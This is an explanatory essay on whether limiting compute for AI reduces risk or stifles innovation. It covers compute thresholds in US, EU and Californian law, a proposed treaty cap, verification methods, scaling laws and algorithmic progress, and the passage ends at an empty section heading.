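# Limiting compute for AI: does it reduce risk or stifle innovation?

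## What it means to limit compute

Compute is the processing power that developers use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Building one of the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips working together, which few organisations can afford. Since 2023, governments have written compute thresholds into law, and researchers and campaigners have proposed going further by banning anyone from using more than a fixed amount. Supporters of limits regard compute as the one ingredient of dangerous AI that a government can measure and withhold. Opponents expect limits to slow useful research and push AI work to other countries.

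The legal history of limiting compute starts on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It required developers to report to the government if they used more than a certain amount of compute for training. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, call it the first living example of a compute threshold. In November 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* offered a draft agreement for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with principles borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Both ideas are called limiting compute, but the order did not prohibit any training, while the treaty would have prohibited a great deal. Evidence about the effects of one is therefore a poor guide to the effects of the other.

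### Counting operations

Pistillo and colleagues explain that "compute" commonly means either the hardware itself or the amount of calculation a job takes. Most of the rules concern the amount of calculation, whose unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. One FLOP is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. Engineers measure a chip's speed in operations per second, or FLOP/s. Pistillo and colleagues compare the compute behind a model to the distance a car has travelled; in that comparison, FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed.

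Even specialists confuse total operations with operations per second. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a useful comparison of AI laws from a Washington think tank, describes the legal thresholds as operations "per second", but they are totals. A developer can therefore cross the same threshold by running a few chips for a long time or many chips for a short time.

The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, which makes large differences look small. For example, 10^26 is a hundred times 10^24.

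Training compute is the total used to build a model. Inference compute is what the model uses afterwards, each time it answers a question or carries out a task. The laws count training compute. California's statute includes later rounds of training, so a developer who modifies an existing model has to add the new operations to the old. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the threshold regimes of the United States, the European Union and Britain and found that none of them attaches any obligation to inference compute.

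The usual unit for hardware is the H100-equivalent, based on Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip. It expresses any mix of chips as the number of H100s with the same computing power, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

With a speed for the chip, a total in FLOP becomes a number of machines and a length of time. An H100 in a real training run manages about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. (The figure in the brochure is higher, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other.) For a run of 10^24 FLOP on one chip:

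10^24 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^14 FLOP/s) = 2.5 × 10^9 seconds

A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, so the chip would need about 79 years. A thousand chips sharing the work would need about 29 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP is a hundred times larger, so the same thousand chips would need about eight years, and a developer would need 100,000 chips to finish it in a month.

The least certain figure in this calculation is the speed, which depends on how busy the engineers keep the chips and how many digits of precision they give each number. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases its estimates for training runs on low-precision arithmetic at half of the chip's top speed. On an H100 that would be roughly 10^15 operations per second, and the thousand chips would finish in 12 days instead of 29. Conversions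 of this kind are therefore accurate to within a factor of two or three, which is enough here because the instruments themselves differ by factors of ten and a hundred.

### Six measures under one name

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which developers take on certain duties. The threshold itself doesn't forbid anything. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), for example, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, although the term ordinarily means one of the most capable models of the day. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, a developer who releases such a model must publish a transparency report about it. If the model is involved in a serious incident of a kind the law defines, the developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15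 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A company that meets these requirements may still train a model ten times the size. The closest thing to a prohibition is the duty to follow the plan, which can make a company's own promises legally binding.

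A cap on training compute prohibits any run above the limit, however careful the developer is and however many reports it files. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require official approval for runs from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP. The approval requirement is an in-between case, written as a threshold but acting as a cap for any developer whose request is refused.

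A scheme can include both a limit on computation and a lower threshold above which safety standards apply. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that an international agency set both, with the limit legally binding in every member country. The limit and the threshold would cover running AI systems as well as training them. The agency could later lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms.

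A cap on hardware restricts how many chips anyone may keep, or keep in one place, even if they have no intention of training anything large. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in total in 2025) outside monitored sites. The number is this small to make a banned run hard to carry out in secret. At the rate used above, 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, 16 chips need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24, which would give inspectors time to find the run or better algorithms time to overtake it.

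Export controls restrict sellers by forbidding them to supply specified chips, or sometimes computing services, to certain foreign customers without a government licence. American controls on AI chips are based on the chip's performance, and they leave American developers free to train models of any size at home. Foreign buyers also break no limit on training if they can get computing another way, for instance by renting it, which is the subject of a US rule of November 2026. Export controls can also restrict access to a finished model instead of compute. In June 2026, as CSIS describes, the US government used an export control directive to block access by non-citizens to two models from the AI company Anthropic.

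Limits on data-centre construction prohibit a site's owners and builders from building a data centre or connecting it to the electricity grid. A local authority may impose such a limit because of power bills or water use, without considering the dangers of AI. The limits affect AI developers indirectly, through the price and availability of computing, but don't restrict how they use the chips in existing data centres.

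Limits on the pace of development are the loosest of the six. They forbid a developer to start or release its next model until a waiting period ends or a test is passed, and they would mainly bind the leading companies. They need not mention compute, though compute is one way to define which models have to wait. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver so that competitors can coordinate on safety. Constantin adds that Europe had already written much of this into law in August 2025.

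### What is in force in December 2026

The table gives the main instruments, with the number of H100s that would reach each amount in about a month.

| Instrument | Amount | H100s for a month | Effect | Legal status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 | Developer reports to the government | Not in force (October 2023 to January 2025) |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 | Model presumed to pose systemic risk; extra duties | In force |
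| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 | Developer publishes safety information and reports incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| US chip export controls | No total; depends on the chip | – | Seller needs a licence for some customers | In force since October 2022, with many revisions |
| Proposed treaty cap | 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 | Nobody may carry out the run | A proposal without legal force |

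President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, and no federal threshold has replaced it. Federal law has not displaced the state thresholds either. The main attempts to override state AI laws have been an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*). The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, though one of its two sponsors now wants stronger state laws to survive.

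The European threshold stayed the same over the year, despite pressure to change it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pressed for a higher threshold to spare their own firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also favoured a revision. By April 2026 the European Commission had still not committed itself, and Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months.

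In May 2026 the EU amended the AI Act, mostly because the authorities were not ready for some of its other parts. The amended text, as given in the European Commission's *Article 51* on 27 July, keeps the threshold at 10^25. The Commission can still change the number without a new law, and can still classify a smaller model as a systemic risk if its capabilities warrant it. The rules for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and according to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025), enforcement began on 2 August 2026.

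California's SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the law's definition of a frontier model. This follows the advice of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which describes thresholds as often imperfect but necessary, and recommends that governments be able to replace the measure a threshold uses as well as its number.

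Other states have copied the approach. New York's law uses the same compute benchmark as California's and exempts academic research at accredited universities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The accounting firm KPMG says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has enacted a similar law that goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers.

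None of these laws sets a maximum or requires a model to be safe before its release. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) finds no substantive standard in Californian law that a frontier model must meet. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. According to CSIS, none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains that provision. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53's more modest purpose as producing evidence about AI risks for later policy. The export controls are the only instrument in the table that is both in force and able to restrict access to compute, and they restrict it only for foreign customers.

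The proposed cap is also much lower than the thresholds in the laws, at a tenth of the European one and a hundredth of the Californian one. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. The treaty would have forbidden both models, although both fall below the thresholds at which the EU presumes a systemic risk and California asks for a report.

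The most common objections to limits are that they would deprive scientists of tools, give up a national lead and drive developers abroad. All of these assume that limits prevent somebody from doing a piece of work. A cap does this by design, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would forgo beneficial AI capabilities, cede the American lead and impose costs on industry. Under a threshold, the work goes ahead and the developer pays for compliance. That cost is real enough that France and Germany lobbied over it, but the money goes to lawyers and testing, and in California the heaviest duties fall only on companies with revenue above $500 million.

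### The two arguments

The case for limiting compute, in the strong sense of withholding it, has five premises.

1. Governments can count compute and withhold it, which they cannot do nearly as well with data, ideas or skilled people.
2. Dangerous capabilities appear mainly in models that took a great deal of compute.
3. Holding compute down delays those capabilities, because better algorithms do not make up the difference.
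4. The limit reaches enough of the world's developers that the work does not carry on somewhere else.
5. People use the time gained to make AI safer.

If all of these claims are true, limiting compute reduces risk. The case against a limit rests on four claims, and its conclusion is that a limit stifles innovation and adds little safety.

6. The amount of compute is a poor guide to danger, and a worse one as algorithms improve, so a limit stops harmless models and misses harmful ones.
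7. Useful research needs the same chips and sometimes the same scale, so a limit takes away benefits along with dangers.
8. Firms, researchers and data centres move to places without the limit, or find a way around it. (The usual word for this is leakage.)
9. Delay does not make AI safer by itself, and it may create an overhang, a stock of unused chips or methods that allows a sudden jump in capability once the limit ends.

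Each step of the first argument depends on the others, so an opponent needs to refute only one. Premise 6 is an objection to premises 2 and 3, premise 8 to premise 4, and premise 9 to premise 5. Premise 7 could be true without refuting any step, in which case the disagreement is about whether the safety justifies the drawbacks. Scher and colleagues think it does, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the drawbacks they concede. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million could accept every step of the argument and still reject the treaty.

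A threshold also needs only parts of two of the five premises: the counting half of premise 1, and a weak version of premise 2, that large training runs are a reasonable place to start looking. Pistillo and colleagues defend it on those terms, as a filter that triggers further scrutiny. Premise 6 can still weaken the case for a threshold somewhat, since an outdated number picks out the wrong models, and premise 8 might weaken it a little if compliance became expensive enough. Premises 7 and 9 hardly affect it. So a person can consistently oppose every cap and support SB 53. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, comes close to that position. It calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

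## Why compute can be measured and controlled

Premise 1 of the case for limits is that governments can measure and withhold compute much more easily than the other ingredients of AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest argument for this premise. Several of its nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, which has an obvious stake in how governments regulate AI. Four of the nineteen wrote a summary, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues), which calls suspicion about that stake healthy.

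Sastry and colleagues rate four inputs to AI by how easily an outsider can find them, deny them to someone, count them, and control them through a few suppliers.

| Input | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

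The ratings are judgements, not measurements, and there is a serious objection to each of the four "high" marks for compute.

### Four properties and their limits

Unlike data and algorithms, compute on the scale of a frontier training run is hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s would draw more than 25 megawatts, about as much as 20,000 American homes, even before networking and cooling. The data centres that house such clusters can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars, and they need permits and large grid connections. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of more than 100 megawatts existed in 2023.

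However, large data centres are easier to detect than small ones, and the compute limits under discussion differ by a factor of a hundred. At the same power draw per chip, a month-long run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s needs about 130 megawatts. A month-long run of 10^24 FLOP, the level of the proposed treaty cap, needs 1,000 H100s and about 1.3 megawatts, which would not stand out in an industrial district. Detectability therefore helps much less in enforcing a low cap than a high threshold. Sastry and colleagues also concede that a state could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial building, though nobody had shown this for an AI supercomputer when they wrote. Spreading training over many small sites could weaken monitoring further.

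Compute is excludable because chips are physical objects. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and two users cannot have the same operations at the same time. Algorithms are harder to control because anyone who downloads a paper describing one can copy it for free. In the 1970s, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

Withholding compute can stop people from building a model, but it does little to stop them from using one they have downloaded or stolen, because a trained model is easy to copy and running a single copy takes far fewer chips than training did. A government also needs power over whoever has the chips. It can give orders to a company at home, but it depends on others' cooperation to control chips that have gone abroad. The power to refuse chips can also be abused. Sastry and colleagues warn that large companies could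 try to use it for their own ends, and that centralised power has often been used to suppress dissent.

Compute is easier to quantify than other inputs to AI, most clearly talent. An official can count chips and look up their speed, whereas citation counts, the obvious way to measure researchers, favour older people and vary by field. It is harder to decide which operations to count. Heim and Koessler acknowledge in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that no standard method exists. They would count only pre-training, the long main run on a large body of data. Later tuning usually added about 1%, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. The EU and California also count the later stages.

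The choice makes little difference to the total as long as later stages stay that small. But Heim and Koessler, who leave those stages out, also report that improvements after pre-training can raise a model's abilities as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Their total can therefore omit work that adds little compute but greatly affects what the model can do.

The last property is that few firms make the chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make most of the world's advanced AI chips. The research firm TrendForce estimated TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking at 72.5% for the second quarter (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Another firm estimated it at 75% for the third quarter, with Samsung at about 6.4% and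 China's SMIC at about 5% (Lahiri, *What Is Going on With Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?*). Both estimates include simple chips that many factories can produce, so TSMC's share of AI chips is probably higher.

The market is also concentrated further along the supply chain. Nvidia's designs account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI also calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that each item on the main international control list for nuclear materials and equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

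But this concentration may not last, and export controls give the excluded country a reason to end it. It is already weakening in China, the country the controls target, though it is increasing elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Huawei now supplies China with more AI computing power than Nvidia does, at least by rated speed, after Nvidia's official exports there paused. Worldwide, TSMC's share and the five American owners' share have both grown. Chinese companies own just over 5% of AI compute, a share that has fallen over time, though this figure excludes smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

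### Calculating a run before it starts

A developer can work out the training compute of a planned model with a short formula. For language models the usual approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. For each token, the model performs roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

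Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25, above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk, and 38 times the proposed treaty cap. It is well below the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53 and President Biden's revoked order.

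The developer chooses both inputs in advance, and has good reason to choose carefully because large runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $70 million in chip rental alone, assuming what they call a rather optimistic price of $1.80 an hour for an H100. A regulator can therefore ask how much compute a developer plans to use before training begins. The cost also keeps small firms and universities below a high threshold, though less so each year, because the computing a dollar buys has been doubling roughly every two years.

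Heim and Koessler also argue that training compute is hard to game. A developer can tune a model to score lower on a particular test without making it much less useful, but cutting training compute does more damage. To bring Llama 3.1 405B under 10^25 operations at the same size, Meta would have had to cut the training text to about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of what it used, which would have produced a weaker model with the same methods. The argument only holds for fixed methods, because as methods improve, developers can train equally capable models with less compute.

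The formula is rough in other ways too. It covers only pre-training, and for models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, it should count only the active parameters. The total can also be calculated from hardware use. At the rate used earlier, 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 26 million H100-hours. If the chips are rented, their owner has a record of the hours used, and an auditor can compare the total calculated from that record with the one from the formula.

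A capability test, by contrast, scores a model's performance on tasks, so the model must be at least partly trained. Heim and Koessler accept that such tests are a better guide to risk than compute is, but they object to using them as the first filter. Protection against theft, for example, has to be in place during training, so a test at the end comes too late to show that the developer needed it. Belfield adds that people often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release.

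Like Pistillo and colleagues, Heim and Koessler treat a compute threshold as a filter, and they would use tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. EU law similarly singles out online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, then requires them to assess their risks. A cap has no such second stage, so it depends much more on compute being a good predictor of danger.

### What outsiders can check today

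The calculation so far assumes that the developer reports honest figures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that neither the United States, the European Union nor Britain had set up an independent technical way to verify them. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing compute rules as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. The ratings are based on published research, and where sources disagreed, Ansari used the more cautious rating. The table covers the questions an inspector would most want to answer.

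| Question | Method | Readiness, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the large data centres? | Power use, heat images, inspections | Deployable |
| Where is a particular chip? | Timing of signals; a register of chips | Near-term |
| How much computing does a cloud customer use? | Billing records | Deployable |
| Who is the customer? | Identity checks | Near-term |
| Is a job AI training? | Software that classifies workloads | Deployable if the cloud company and customer cooperate |
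| Did a run obey the rules? | Secure hardware that vouches for the job | Requires research and development |

Large data centres are easy to find, but it is harder to tell what they are being used for, because climate simulations and financial models also use a great deal of power for long periods. According to Ansari, nobody has published how often power monitoring would misclassify this work as AI training. Inspectors could visit without any new technology, but they cannot watch every site continuously.

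To locate a chip, a server at a known place sends it a coded challenge and times the reply. Since no signal can travel faster than light, a quick enough reply proves that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites research estimating that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, less than the price of 50 H100s. Location checks would not reveal what a chip is doing, but they would help to enforce export controls, which rest on the assumption that someone can check where chips go after the sale.

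Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, of what type and for how long, because they charge for them. Heim and colleagues point out that providers can get hints about the work from such records without reading the customer's data. For instance, a cluster that serves a model to the public has constant internet traffic, while one that trains a model usually reads data stored on site. But each provider's records cover only its own machines, and a developer that owns its chips does not appear in them.

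Software can also sort AI training from other work. In one set of experiments, it was right 95% of the time across ten types of model. Even at that accuracy, most of the jobs it flags could be false alarms if training is rare. If one job in a hundred is AI training and the software misclassifies 5% of jobs of either kind, then out of 10,000 jobs it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, or about five false alarms for every real find. The ratio would improve on the largest clusters, where training is more common. It could get worse if customers try to disguise their work, which nobody has systematically tested.

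The purpose of a computing job is the hardest thing to establish. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, has suggested that cloud companies screen processes as well as customers. The United States Studies Centre, which interviewed him, gives the example of telling a job that designs a medicine from one that trains a cyber weapon. Ansari cites research finding that such detailed checks currently require looking directly at the customer's code or data, which companies guard closely. Some chips, including the H100, have a sealed area that could in principle be used to prove a fact about a job without exposing the rest. But a frontier training run uses thousands of chips, and Ansari says this method does not yet work across many at once.

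How much these gaps matter depends on the rule. A domestic reporting threshold can rely mostly on billing records and developers' own figures, backed by penalties for lying. A treaty between rivals needs proof that does not depend on anyone's good faith, and the tools for that are the least developed in Ansari's survey. The most basic tool would be a meter inside each chip that counts operations. H100s already contain counters, but Nvidia built them for finding faults, and the chips' owners could tamper with them. Ansari argues that a meter need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, which is the standard nuclear inspectors use. Remote off-switches are no more developed, and they also face the political objection that countries importing chips would be giving the countries that make them the power to turn the chips off.

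Ansari cites an estimate that hardware of this kind would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years to get enough of it into data centres. If work had begun in April 2026, enough would be in place by late 2031 at the earliest, and possibly not until 2034. The plan also depends on whether the few companies that now dominate chipmaking still do by then, because a meter is of little use if buyers can get good chips without one.

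## How well compute tracks dangerous capability

Even a perfect meter would only measure how many operations went into a model. That number matters for safety only if models that used more operations tend to be more dangerous, which is premise 2 of the case for limits. Premise 6 of the case against them is that compute is a poor guide to danger and gets worse each year. Each side is right about some comparisons. More compute usually means more capability among models that share the same methods, but when models come from different years or had different kinds of training, the one with less compute can be much more capable.

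### What scaling laws predict

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, and developers measure its errors with a quantity called loss. They take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, find its negative logarithm, and average the result over a large body of text:

loss = average of −ln(probability given to the actual next token)

A lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

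Scaling laws describe how loss falls as developers spend more compute on pre-training. A common form is:

loss ≈ floor + a ÷ compute^b

The floor is the loss from the part of the text that no model could predict. Researchers estimate a and b from small training runs, and can then forecast a large model's loss before paying to train it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool for such forecasts.

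The forecast is an average over all the text, most of which has nothing to do with hacking or pathogens. Dangerous tasks also tend to require many steps in a row to go right. Suppose a cyberattack takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will succeed in about 1% of attempts (0.8^20 ≈ 0.012). At 90% per step it succeeds in 12% of attempts, and at 98% in 67%. Steady improvement on single steps can therefore look like a new ability appearing suddenly, and the loss curve does not show at what point that will happen.

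OpenAI's history fits this pattern. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reports the loss of successive OpenAI models on a private set of text. According to the summary in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation, while GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 and could usefully reason step by step. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. It had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year when it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76 and began getting answers to long-standing questions one after another.

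According to Pachocki, OpenAI could not easily have predicted which abilities would arrive at which score. He expects more abilities to emerge between 0.68 and 0.7, but the company cannot say what they are, and its tests may not cover them. This supports the general claim that bigger training runs bring dangerous abilities, but it also means nobody can derive a safe amount of compute from a scaling law, so setting a cap at 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP is a matter of judgement.

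### Compute against better methods

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured the relationship directly. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests, and found that capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. However, newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so the plain correlation gives compute some of the credit for the algorithms. To separate the two, Ho and colleagues looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, Meta had used the same methods and data at several sizes. They fitted this line to each family:

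capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the return on compute and b is the quality of the methods. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39 points. That is slightly more than the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o (1.77) and its larger GPT-4.5 (2.09).

Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore have kept capability constant while cutting training compute each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The leading models gained about 0.55 points a year from compute and methods together. If training runs had stopped growing while methods kept improving at the same rate, capability would still have risen by about 0.3 points a year (Ho and colleagues put the range at 0.1 to 0.5). On the central estimate, then, a freeze on the size of training runs would slow progress by nearly half. Premise 3,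 that better algorithms do not make up for less compute, is only partly true.

New kinds of training change the relationship between compute and capability more than steady improvement does. OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Such models learn this through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts problems and the software rewards good answers. On the same scale, o3 scored 2.51, or 0.74 points above GPT-4o. By the formula, a developer using only the older methods would have needed about 80 times as much compute for the same gain (e^(0.74/0.168) ≈ 82). The multiple ranges from about 40 to nearly 500, depending on which Llama family is used to estimate k.

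OpenAI also made a larger model, GPT-4.5, which many people found disappointing. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI judged it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. Earlier GPT models had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. GPT-5 broke that pattern, since following it would have required about 10^27 FLOP.

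The clearest evidence against a fixed compute threshold came in December 2026. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. These models would not count as frontier models under California's SB 53. Yet some of them advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish credits much of the recent improvement in AI to better algorithms.

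backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute, and notes that the totals include reinforcement learning. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. If they did, compute may still pick out the very top of the field, though a threshold of 10^26 misses a good deal just below it.

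### How long a fixed cap lasts

Algorithmic progress matters most for a cap, because a cap has to keep dangerous models out of reach for as long as it is in force. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) collects estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls, which range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is 6-fold, with a range of 1 to 50. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, they got 9-fold, with a range of 3 to 40.

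Most of this spread comes from differences in k. A lower k means that compute contributes less to capability, so methods must have contributed more. The Llama 3.1 family has the lowest k and gives an estimate of 20-fold a year, while the two older families give 4-fold and 5-fold. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

If a capability needs 10^26 FLOP today and methods improve g-fold each year, the number of years until it needs only 10^24 is:

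years = ln(100) ÷ ln(g)

The table also shows that 16 H100s, the number the proposed treaty would allow outside monitored sites, take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Years from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP | Years from 10^26 to 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 2.2 |

If the compute needed for a given capability falls 10-fold a year, a cap of 10^24 keeps a capability that takes 10^26 today out of reach for two years. After that the agency in charge has to lower the cap, which supporters of caps generally accept. But each reduction forbids more ordinary work and requires inspectors to watch smaller clusters. Barnett, who works at the institute behind the treaty proposal, concedes that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically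 dangerous model. He also thinks governments would need to restrict some AI research to hold progress back for more than a few months.

The calculation may understate how effective caps would be, because it assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small runs as in large ones. Ho and colleagues make the same assumption because they lack data, and suggest that savings might come faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21. If so, small runs would catch up more slowly than the table implies. The table also assumes that methods would keep improving at the same rate under a cap, which supporters of caps dispute.

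### What the count leaves out

A developer can also get more out of a model without adding to its training compute, by using more compute at inference. The model can then reason for longer, or make many attempts and keep the best. Ansari's *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that compensates with more inference compute. Those figures are illustrative, but on one difficult mathematics contest for American school pupils, a hundredfold increase in inference compute did raise scores from roughly 20% to 80%.

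Supporters of limits reply that inference needs hardware too. Barnett points out that if dangerous results take a great deal of inference, perhaps only the large clusters that inspectors already monitor could produce them. The user also has to pay for inference on every new task, whereas training is paid for once. This reply is fair for a capability that models can only just achieve, but it weakens as models improve and need less inference for the same task.

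Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a more capable one, hides compute in a different way. The student model needs little training compute of its own because it benefits from the compute used to train its teacher. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate of algorithmic progress for this reason. A reporting threshold can easily miss the student. A cap works better because students need a teacher and the cap prevents new teachers above the limit, but it does nothing about capable models that already exist. Distillation is also only one way followers keep up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* lists others, including efficiency gains that leading laboratories have already proven and ideas that spread through blog posts and house parties.

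Further training of an existing model takes even less compute. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on developers who stay under a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of other models, or expanding a model they already have. The law can respond by counting compute cumulatively, as California does when it adds a developer's new operations to the old ones. Under that rule, anyone who fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B starts from 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, far above the proposed treaty cap, however little they add. This is hard to enforce because a small addition needs only a few chips, so an inspector who looks for large clusters will not find it.

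Specialised biology models pose a different problem, because their danger comes from their subject and they may need little compute. President Biden's order set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models based on DNA or RNA data, a thousandth of the general one. A hundred H100s would reach the lower threshold in about a month. Such a threshold works only if the regulator knows what data a run uses, which it cannot learn from chip counts or electricity bills. The Californian and European thresholds apply only to general-purpose models, and a worldwide cap of 10^24 FLOP would still permit a biology model trained with 10^23. Premise 2 is therefore weak for this danger, and rules about data or laboratory materials would probably do more to reduce it.

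### The case for dropping thresholds

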